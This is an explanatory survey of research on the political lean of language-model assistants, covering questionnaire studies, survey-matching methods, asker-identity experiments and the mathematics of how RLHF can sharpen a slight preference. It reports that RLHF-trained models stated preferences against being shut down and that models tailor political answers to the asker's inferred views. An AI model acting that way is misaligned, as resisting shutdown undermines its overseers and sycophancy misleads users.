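# Political views expressed by language models and the effect of RLHF

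## What did the first studies find when they asked language models about politics?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and uses this to write text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People ask them about abortion, taxes and elections, and since 2022 researchers have systematically tested how they answer. In most of these tests, the answers lean left of the public that the researchers compare them with. A political lean here means that a model's answers consistently tend towards positions associated with one political side, and does not imply that the model believes anything.

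Researchers disagree about how large the political lean is, which part of a model's training produces it, and whether the usual tests measure it properly. Much of this disagreement goes back to four studies published between December 2022 and June 2023. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the figures below are historical, but researchers still use the studies' methods and repeat their claims.

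### How developers make an assistant

Developers first train a network on a large amount of text, much of it from the web, solely to predict the next piece of text. The result is a base model. It continues a text the way its sources might have, and those sources include online writers from every political camp. All later training, which turns the base model into an assistant, is called post-training.

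In 2022, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published an influential training method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues. Hired workers wrote examples of the behaviour the researchers wanted, and the researchers trained the base model GPT-3 on them. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The workers then ranked several of the model's outputs from better to worse, and the researchers used the rankings in the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

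*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. First, people compare the model's answers and mark the one they prefer. Second, a separate network, the reward model, is trained on these comparisons to predict, as a score, how much the raters would like any answer. Third, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

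Politics can enter this procedure through the raters, even if nobody intends it. OpenAI reported that roughly half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old. It selected raters whose judgements agreed with those of its own researchers. Raters also disagree, and in three projects that Casper and colleagues cite, agreement among raters, or between raters and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77%. A single reward model reduces such disagreements to one score, which favours the majority's preferences.

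Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses people's preferences to guide a model, and it achieves much the same result as RLHF in fewer steps. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer can skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons of answers. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model.

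### Stronger views and more liberal views

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) supplied the early evidence that RLHF changes political answers. Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had language models write 154 datasets of test questions, then used them to compare models with more and less training. Models with more RLHF expressed stronger views on gun rights and immigration. Perez and colleagues called this inverse scaling, meaning that more training made the behaviour worse. The label assumes that an assistant should be reserved about such topics. The study also recorded other unwelcome behaviour in trained models, including sycophancy, which is the tendency to fit answers to the user's perceived views, and stated preferences against being shut down.

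Later papers describe the political finding differently. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) says Perez and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can make political views "more extreme" than the original model's. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, say the same study showed that RLHF skews models towards liberal stances. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, give an account between these two, in which models express strong views usually associated with the left, for instance on gun rights.

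Making a model's answers stronger is different from making them more liberal. Suppose a model is asked whether gun laws should be stricter. If training moves it from 60% "yes" to 95% "yes", its answers have become both stronger and more liberal. If training moves it from 40% to 5%, they have become stronger and more conservative. A move from 30% to 50% makes them more liberal but weaker, because the model now splits evenly.

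There is good reason to expect RLHF to strengthen a model's political views, whatever their direction. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for giving the top-scoring answer with high probability, rather than as often as that answer occurs in the training text. Casper and colleagues list the resulting loss of variety among RLHF's known problems. A base model whose answers lean slightly left could therefore lean heavily left after RLHF, even if the raters introduced no new political bias. The raters could also have pushed the model left, and the finding that its views got stronger is consistent with both explanations.

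### ChatGPT and the voting-advice questionnaires

*The political ideology of conversational AI* (Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, 2023), the first study of ChatGPT's political views, used political parties as the reference point for judging which way its answers leaned. Within weeks of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the researchers gave it the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website where voters agree or disagree with a list of statements and learn which party matches them best. They also gave it the Dutch equivalent, the StemWijzer, and the Political Compass, an online test that places people on a left–right economic axis and a libertarian–authoritarian social axis.

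The three questionnaires hold 38, 30 and 62 statements. After running every statement once, Hartmann and colleagues ran the German and the Compass statements five more times each, for a total of 630 prompts: once unchanged, once in reverse order, once with polite phrasing, once negated and once in Spanish. Every prompt was forced-choice, meaning the model had to pick one of a few fixed answers. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) reports that the team typed the prompts into the chat window by hand.

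In Germany, ChatGPT's answers matched the Greens best, at 72.4%, followed by the Socialists at 67.1% and the Social Democrats at 64.5%. The match was 55.3% for both the Liberals and the Conservatives, and 38.2% for the Nationalists. In the Netherlands, the answers also matched the Greens best, at 47%, followed by the Socialists and the Social Democrats at 40% each. On the Political Compass, ChatGPT scored around (−7, −5), well inside the left-libertarian quadrant. David Rozado's separate test placed a GPT-3.5 model in the same quadrant. Hartmann and colleagues described the pattern as pro-environmental and left-libertarian.

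The individual answers are more mixed than the summary. ChatGPT answered in favour of higher taxes on air travel, tighter limits on rent increases, a minimum wage of 12 euros and voting at 16, but against a general speed limit on motorways, which all three left-leaning parties wanted. Like the Conservatives, it supported keeping the constitutional limit on public debt, abolishing the solidarity surcharge on income tax, and granting asylum only to the politically persecuted. It answered "neutral" on a wealth tax.

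The Greens came first or tied for first in all six German runs, but the parties' scores varied. When the team repeated the same prompts in the same order, the Greens fell from 72.4% to 65.8% and the Nationalists rose from 38.2% to 44.7%.

Hartmann and colleagues also compared ChatGPT with the German electorate. They divided each party's match score by the sum of all six, treated the result as the probability of voting for that party, and found ChatGPT 13.7 percentage points more favourable to the Socialists than real voters were. This second figure deserves more caution because the method automatically favours small parties. A model that agreed equally with all six parties would get 16.7% for each, about 11 points above the Socialists' share of the vote.

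Casper and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF. But it can't show that, because Hartmann and colleagues tested one finished product without comparing it to a base model. They listed three possible sources of the lean: the web text, the human trainers, and the filters OpenAI used to block harmful content.

### OpinionQA and the American public

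Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, including models from before and after training on human feedback. They compared the models with the American public rather than with political parties. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. The topics include guns, privacy, family life, driverless cars and trust in science. Because Pew records who gave which answer, the researchers could compare each model with Americans as a whole and with 60 groups, such as Democrats, widowed people or those over 65.

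For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer letter as the next piece of text, rather than collecting a single answer. They set the "refused" option aside and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%. This gave them a spread of answers for the model that they could compare with the spread from real people.

The score for one question is

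$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{WD}}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of answer options and WD is the Wasserstein distance: the least total movement that turns one spread of answers into the other, counting one unit for moving everybody by one option. Dividing by $N-1$, the largest distance possible, keeps the score between 0 and 1. The overall score is the average over all questions. Santurkar and colleagues chose this measure because survey answers come in an order. If everyone in the country says "a great deal", a model that says "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that says "not at all", and a measure that only checks for identical answers would miss the difference.

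In an invented example, a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The public splits 50/30/15/5% and the model 10/20/30/40%. To match the model, 40% of the public has to move from the first option to the second, 50% from the second to the third, and 35% from the third to the fourth. The distance is 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.35 = 1.25. With four options, $N-1$ is 3, so the score is 1 − 1.25/3, or about 0.58.

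No model matched the public well. Each of the 60 groups had views closer to the general population's than any of the nine models did. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

The scores by political self-description show what changed across OpenAI's models. The base model is davinci. The other three had post-training.

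| Respondents | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.707 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

The base model, davinci, agreed about equally with very conservative people (0.772) and liberals (0.774). Text-davinci-003 agreed less with both, but the drop was larger for very conservative people (to 0.661) than for liberals (to 0.721). It leaned liberal only in the sense that its agreement with everyone else had fallen even more. The closest income group also changed, from people earning under $30,000 for davinci to those earning over $100,000 for text-davinci-003.

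Part of the explanation is that text-davinci-003's answers had become more concentrated as well as more liberal. On most questions it put more than 99% of the probability on a single option, which real groups never do. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was above 99%. When Santurkar and colleagues replaced each group's real answers with that group's most common answer, text-davinci-003 matched liberals and moderates well. They wrote that such models "almost embody caricatures of those groups".

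However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because davinci and text-davinci-003 are not the same model before and after training. The paper's list of models describes text-davinci-003 as an improved version of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI built on a different starting model, code-davinci-002. The list also says that text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 were trained with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning, yet the table already shows gaps between liberals and the very conservative of 0.018 and 0.033, respectively. AI21's j1-grande and its instruction-tuned successor are a better-matched pair. Between them, agreement with very conservative people fell from 0.805 to 0.778, while agreement with liberals hardly moved, from 0.786 to 0.788. This shift is in the same direction and about half the size, without the general collapse in agreement. However, AI21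 had disclosed too little for the researchers to be sure that the original j1-grande was a pure base model.

The lean also varied by topic. On religion, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 aligned with conservatives. Santurkar and colleagues found that the group text-davinci-003 matched best overall was also its best match on a given topic only 57.5% of the time. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found something similar in later models, which were moderate on average but took strong positions in opposite directions on different issues. When told to answer 500 contentious questions as a member of a particular group, most models moved modestly closer to that group's views, but the differences between well-matched and poorly matched groups remained.

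Santurkar and colleagues did not propose the American average as a target for models. *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023), a summary by Stanford HAI, the university institute that promoted the work, quotes Santurkar as saying that OpinionQA "is not a benchmark that should be optimized". A model with a perfect score would copy the public's prejudices along with its opinions.

Later studies found that most newer models also lean left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) gave 1,540 Pew questions to six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the person asking gave no political identity, each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57–63% of the questions. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses role-play over several turns instead of a survey, placed seven of eight models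 between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged −7.8, which is statistically indistinguishable from the centre.

### Opinions in other countries

An answer that is left of centre in Texas may be ordinary in Denmark. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method beyond the United States. Esin Durmus had worked on OpinionQA and was by then at Anthropic. The dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic project. The team tested one Anthropic model, trained with RLHF and with Constitutional AI, which trains a model using a short list of written principles. They measured similarity differently, with the Jensen–Shannon distance,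 which compares two spreads of answers and ignores the order of the options.

When asked the questions plainly, the model gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers were again far less varied than people's. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose it. Even the closest country's answers were far from the model's on that question.

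Durmus and colleagues then tried two ways of changing the model's answers. The first was to ask how someone from a named country would respond. Overall, this made the answers most similar to those of people in that country, but they sometimes reflected stereotypes. Asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model by default answered "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time, but this rose to 73.9% when the prompt asked for a Russian's answer. About 31% of Russians actually say so, the same share as among Americans. Another 42.1% of Russians call it acceptable, an answer the model gave 0.5% of the time when asked to respond as a Russian.

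The second way was to translate the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, but this did not bring the answers closer to the opinions of people who speak those languages. Answers to the Russian questions still resembled American, Canadian and European opinion more than Russian opinion. The two methods could also contradict each other. When asked in English how a Turk would see public calls for violent protest, the model answered that the government should be able to prevent them, which is the view of 57% of Turkish respondents. When it was asked the same thing in Turkish, its answer supported the right to make such calls.

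Durmus and colleagues knew of the earlier evidence that more RLHF changes political answers, and they checked whether the amount of RLHF affected whose opinions their model matched. They report in a footnote that, to their surprise, they found no strong effect. This does not contradict Perez and colleagues, because more RLHF could make a model's answers firmer without changing which countries' opinions they match best, and comparing countries reveals little about left and right within one. But the finding is evidence against the idea that each increase in RLHF moves a model steadily towards the opinions of a different public.

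## Do political questionnaires show how a model answers in ordinary use?

The evidence suggests that a model's political lean carries over only partly from one kind of request to another, so a questionnaire score only partly predicts how the model answers in ordinary use. People ask chatbots to explain a policy, draft a speech or help them pick a candidate, but rarely to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree".

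### ChatGPT compared with its own impersonations

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, tried to make the questionnaire method more reliable. They gave ChatGPT the 62 statements of the Political Compass in three ways: plainly, with an instruction to answer as an average Democrat, and with an instruction to answer as an average Republican. A model's answers vary from run to run, so they repeated each version 100 times and shuffled the statements every time. They then averaged the answers to each statement and estimated

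$$\text{Default}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{Political}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\text{Default}_i$ is the average plain answer to statement $i$, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), $\text{Political}_i$ is the average answer in one of the two roles, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the line leaves unexplained. A large positive $\beta_1$ means that the plain answers rise and fall with the impersonated ones.

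When ChatGPT answered without being assigned a role, its answers resembled those it gave when playing a Democrat. In the versions for Brazil and the United Kingdom, they resembled those it gave as a supporter of Lula and of the Labour Party. Motoki and colleagues also ran a placebo test with politically neutral questions, and asked ChatGPT to play radical Democrats and Republicans to see whether the relationship between its answers with and without a role changed as expected.

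This design measures how far ChatGPT's answers are from its own imitation of a Republican. That imitation may be a stereotype, as some of the Russian answers from Durmus and colleagues' model were. Motoki and colleagues checked that ChatGPT could define an average Democrat and Republican, but a model can describe a party accurately and still exaggerate when imitating its supporters.

Critics focused on other problems. Pixel Envy's *Claims About ChatGPT's Supposed Liberal Bias Are Wildly Overstated* quotes the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan on four flaws he considered fatal. The team tested an older model instead of ChatGPT. Its prompt bypassed ChatGPT's usual refusal to give political opinions. Reversing the order of the questions turned a Democratic bias into a Republican one. The prompt was also so long that the model seemed to stop following the task. Shuffling the questions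 100 times averages out the effect of their order, but it doesn't help if the prompt is too long in every run.

In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, a blog post on the dispute, Willison identifies the model Motoki's team tested as the older Da Vinci version of GPT-3, while the University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, says the team used "version 3.5". Both may be right, because OpenAI used the name GPT-3.5 for a family that included text-davinci-003 as well as the model behind ChatGPT. Which model the team tested matters because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to decline controversial political questions, so another model's answers would not show what ChatGPT's users saw.

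The same team later extended its work to longer answers. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2025) examined text and images that ChatGPT produced. They again found political leanings, but this time the size and direction of the leanings depended on the theme.

### Without a forced choice

In AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave ChatGPT the same 62 statements and found that GPT-4 often declined to give an opinion. Willison reports that they also found open questions far more likely than the four fixed options to produce an unbiased answer.

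*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that most earlier studies using the Political Compass had forced models to pick an option. When the researchers removed that pressure, the models gave substantially different answers. The answers also changed with the way the prompt forced a choice, with small differences in wording, and when the models could reply in free text. A forced-choice test can therefore record a position that the model would not take in an open conversation.

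That leaves open whether the format causes the lean. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, each under 300 set-ups that varied the language, the instructions, the order of the options and other features. Most models still scored as left-libertarian on average, but their exact positions changed considerably with the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format. Positions also changed when a model had to reason in free text before choosing.

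Debevc and colleagues also reconstructed the Political Compass's unpublished scoring rules by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. The economic score depends on 18 statements and the social score on 43, so each economic answer carries more weight. Switching an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by an average of 1.11 points on a scale from −10 to 10, compared with 0.47 for a social answer. Random answers produce a score near the centre, so a central score is weak evidence that a model's answers are moderate.

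### Who is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel kept the questions and answer options fixed and changed only the information about the asker in the prompt. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, using the Political Compass, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz and the Pew survey questions. When the prompt included no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three sets of questions.

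The researchers then took the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most and put this sentence before each one, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In another version, the asker was a progressive Democrat. The ranges below cover the six models.

| Asker's stated identity | Share of questions on which the answer was closer to Democrats' |
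|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| None | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed most, falling to 14–15% for the conservative asker. On the Political Compass, scored here from −2 to 2, five of the six models moved into the right half of the scale. GPT-4o stayed in the left half, moving from −1.12 to −0.50. The conservative sentence moved the models' answers about eight times as far as the progressive one, measured by distance from real partisans' answers.

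Törnberg and Schimmel attribute much of this asymmetry to sycophancy. In their view, models already infer from a plain survey question that the asker would like a left-leaning answer, so a progressive introduction adds little. They tested this on the 30 most partisan questions by having the models first say which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no identity given, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time. That rose to 87% for the progressive asker and fell to 19% for the conservative one. When asked to describe the unidentified asker, the models described a researcher, a pollster or someone similar 94% of the time.

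Part of the asymmetry is a ceiling effect. Answers were already closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of questions, so a progressive introduction could add at most 23–30 percentage points, and it added 10–17. The conservative introduction could change the result far more. Törnberg and Schimmel accept this, but note that models that started further left also moved further right (a correlation of 0.80), which they take as a sign that models adjust their answers to the person asking.

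That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from six models and would also appear if the models had treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to play one. They would then all end up at roughly the same political position, so those that began furthest left would have moved furthest. Another of the study's tests is more convincing, because its introduction is hard to read as an instruction to play a role. When the asker claimed to be a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the answers also moved right, though less.

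The models lean left even when the asker doesn't sound like an academic. Törnberg and Schimmel tried introductions from "an ordinary American", a student doing civics homework and a retiree filling in a postal survey. On the 30 most partisan questions, these changed the average distance from Democrats' answers by between −0.01 and +0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1. The conservative introduction increased it by 0.47. The models also placed the unidentified asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost in the middle. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the default lean is real but not a fixed trait. People who reveal nothing about their politics can expect left-leaning answers to such questions, while declared conservatives often get conservative ones.

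### From questionnaires to referendums

Swiss citizens receive an official booklet before each federal referendum. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models the booklets' summaries for 48 votes held between March 2021 and March 2026 and asked them to answer yes or no. Barmettler also gave 66 models Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament.

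Eight models gave usable answers to both Smartvote and the referendums. On Smartvote, they agreed most with the left, and their agreement tended to fall the further right a party stood (an average correlation of −0.77). On the referendums, agreement tended to rise the further right a party stood (+0.34). On Smartvote, the models' agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with Die Mitte, a centrist party. It was 22 points lower on the referendums, where most models agreed most with Die Mitte and the centre-right FDP.

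Barmettler explains this mainly by the models' reluctance to approve change. Left-wing parties more often recommend voting for change, so a model that rejects many proposals will disagree with them even if it has no preference for conservative policies. Grok approved only 3 of the 48 proposals, and a model from the French company Mistral approved only 8. Both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

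The two tests differ in more than how concrete their questions are. Smartvote offers four answers, which are compared with politicians' own replies, while the referendum test offers two, which are compared with official party recommendations. Barmettler argues that fewer options would lower agreement overall without reversing the order of the parties. Smartvote's questions are not especially abstract, though. For example, one is whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

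Models may also have learned the referendum results from their training text. GPT-5.4's votes matched the outcome 97.9% of the time. A model that repeated remembered results would agree most with whichever parties win most often, and this alone could produce higher agreement with centrist parties. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on referendums held after a model's release, but there were at most a handful of these per model.

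Answers also varied by language. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the votes, but the Mistral model did so on only 50%.

### Open questions and writing tasks

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs, which produced 180,126 ratings (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). On 18 of the 30 questions, both Democrats and Republicans rated nearly all the models as left-leaning.

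Ratings like these measure how an answer comes across, and Hall acknowledges that users may see a correct answer as slanted or a wrong one as neutral. But many of the questions depend on values, which facts alone can't settle. When asked about the death penalty, for example, one model from Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. The result is also unlikely to reflect only Republicans' distrust of technology companies, because the parties agreed.

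The Washington Post reached a similar result in mid-2026 with six newer chatbots. According to Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, the test checked whether responses to controversial questions were balanced. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok and Gab's Arya also leaned left more often than not, even though their makers present them as alternatives to liberal chatbots. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, presenting both sides in 93% of cases.

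In Sweden, the models looked more centrist. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write speeches, letters, opinion pieces and other texts before the September 2026 election. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and worded each request in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable way, which made 148,302 requests across the six models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each text from "only pro" to "only con". They had the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the proposals.

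All six models came closest to the Social Democrats, the main centre-left party, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The distances are also not very informative, because a model that wrote only balanced texts would get similar ones. Parties scored −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each proposal and a balanced text scored 0, so such a model would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. All the distances in the study are in that range, from 1.45 to 1.92.

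The supposedly neutral requests also seem to have encouraged agreement. The paper's example asks for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which already favours one side. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals when the request was neutral. On average, the five models other than Grok supported both introducing a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act, and leaned towards imprisoning children. The models were probably writing what the user appeared to want, which is realistic for writing assistance but makes these texts a poor measure of their default position.

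Comparisons between models are more reliable because all six received the same requests. Grok was much more supportive of requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, scoring 1.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, against an average of −0.03 for the others. A general tendency to agree can't fully explain this pattern, because Grok opposed a third legal gender (−0.46) while the others supported it (0.83).

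### Why the rankings differ

Several companies' models land in different places depending on the test:

| Company | American raters, 2025 | Washington Post, 2026 | Swedish writing tasks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Furthest left | Furthest left | Mostly balanced texts |
| Google | Near neutral | Usually both sides | Often balanced texts |
| DeepSeek | Near neutral | Among the furthest left | Often supported the proposal |
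| xAI (Grok) | Second furthest left | Left more often than not | More conservative on migration, crime and gender |

Some of these differences may be real changes, since developers released new models between the American ratings and the later tests. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, points out in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own views.

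The country used as the baseline also matters, because Swedish politics is generally further left than American politics. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American study, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

Another difference is that American raters reported which answers sounded slanted to them, while the Swedish team's classifier recorded whether a text supported the proposal it discussed. A cautious essay in favour of a carbon tax could seem moderate to a reader and still be classified as "mostly pro". The Swedish team had prepared 540 texts for people to check the classifier's work, but had not finished the check when it published.

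### Answers in people's own accounts

None of these tests included the information a chatbot already has about its user. ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations, even when the user has not asked it to remember anything. Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five American states just before the November 2026 midterm elections for *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026). A browser extension sent questions about candidates, government policy and local election news through each participant's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

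ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same, so the researchers compared the difference between answers with and without memory to the difference between two answers in the same setting. Two AI judges, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans) and were not told whether memory was on.

With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, which is a small effect. Memory's overall effect on slant was similar in size, at about 0.1 points on the judges' scale. Some individual answers changed much more. For example, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy received an answer rated 0 without memory and one rated −3 with it. The second answer recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation,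 both with memory on.

The shift is in the same direction as in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, towards the asker's politics, but it is far smaller. Their askers stated a political identity immediately before a forced-choice question. The Princeton participants did not, their earlier chats may have contained little about politics, and ChatGPT could answer at length without choosing a side. The Princeton figures are preliminary, but they suggest that the large reversals in the questionnaire experiment are a poor guide to how much ChatGPT adapts to users who never mention their party.

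## Does RLHF cause the lean, or does it come from the training text?

The training text and RLHF probably both contribute. The text used to train base models contains more left-leaning than right-leaning political writing, and post-training can turn a slight lean into a firm one or replace it with balanced answers. Nobody outside the companies that make assistants like ChatGPT can say how much each stage contributes, so researchers mostly study smaller open models, some of which have public training data.

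### How a slight preference becomes a firm answer

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write the goal of RLHF as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the one after SFT. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the cost of that difference. A large $\beta$ holds the model close to its start.

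This problem has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

An answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$, so that all the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose a model answers a question about banning cars from a city centre in one of two ways, for the ban or against it, each half the time. The reward model scores the answer for the ban 0.2 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After RLHF, that answer is exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, so the model gives it 7.4 times out of 8.4, or 88% of the time.

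A gap of 0.2 represents a very slight preference. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry rule, which converts the gap between two scores into the share of raters who prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 0.2 corresponds to 55% of raters, so a 55–45 split among raters has become an 88–12 split in the model. If 55% of raters had opposed the ban, the model would have become just as firmly opposed. The result depends heavily on $\beta$:

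| $\beta$ | How often the model gives the favoured answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that two rounds of training, with the second starting from the model the first produced, have the same theoretical end point as one round with half the $\beta$. In the example, a second round would take the model from 88% to 98%.

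The result also depends on where the model started. If it had favoured the ban only 20% of the time, the same training would have brought it to 65%. If the reward model had scored both answers equally, the original split would not have changed. So in theory, RLHF strengthens a base model's lean only if the reward favours the same side, though a slight preference is enough.

Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, RLHF would train a model to give the majority's answer every time, even if the majority were only 51% of raters and the reward model represented the raters perfectly. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse.

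### Experiments with controlled training data

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training strengthens the majority view in its data. They started with 200 OpinionQA questions on which Democrats' most common answer differs from Republicans'. They reworded some of these questions for training, mixed the two parties' answers in eleven proportions, and trained three open base models on the mixtures. All the models went through SFT, and some then went through DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question), or both.

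All five training sequences strengthened the majority view on the questions they covered. If most of the training answers were Democratic, the model gave Democratic answers more often than they appeared in its data, and the same happened with Republican majorities. SFT alone had this effect, and had it more strongly than the sequences that ended with GRPO. On questions the training had not covered, the models shifted in the same direction, but less.

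A lean from SFT could also survive later training. When Liu and colleagues gave a model a strong lean and then applied DPO with equal numbers of Democratic and Republican answers, the lean barely changed. A second round of SFT with a roughly even mix removed it.

Ordinary training data is much less political than this. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on widely used datasets and repeatedly asked them 550 open questions on topics such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o classified each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed. The models' positions changed early in SFT, and the direction depended on the dataset. WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, made replies on immigration more neutral. Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, made them more supportive.

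Bhatia and colleagues then applied three kinds of preference training, including DPO and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from the original RLHF method. They concluded that this changed the models' political positions little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets differ mostly in style, not political position. When they trained on pairs of answers they had built to take opposite positions, DPO strongly reinforced the preferred position if the model already tended towards it, while PPO still had almost no effect.

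"Little" is debatable, though. In one set of runs on standard data, PPO raised the probability of a supportive reply by 20 percentage points on climate change and 11 on immigration, and almost all of the increase came from a drop in neutral replies. SFT on Alpaca had raised support on immigration by 15 points in a comparable model. Ordinary preference data can therefore still make a model less neutral, as Perez and colleagues' early results suggest.

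### Assistants compared with base models

If post-training creates the lean, base models should not have it. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave 24 assistants 11 political tests, ten times each. They averaged −3.69 on the Political Compass's economic axis and −4.19 on its social axis, which is left-libertarian. Most of the other tests also placed them left of centre. The Nolan Test instead classified most of them as centrist, and Rozado could not explain why.

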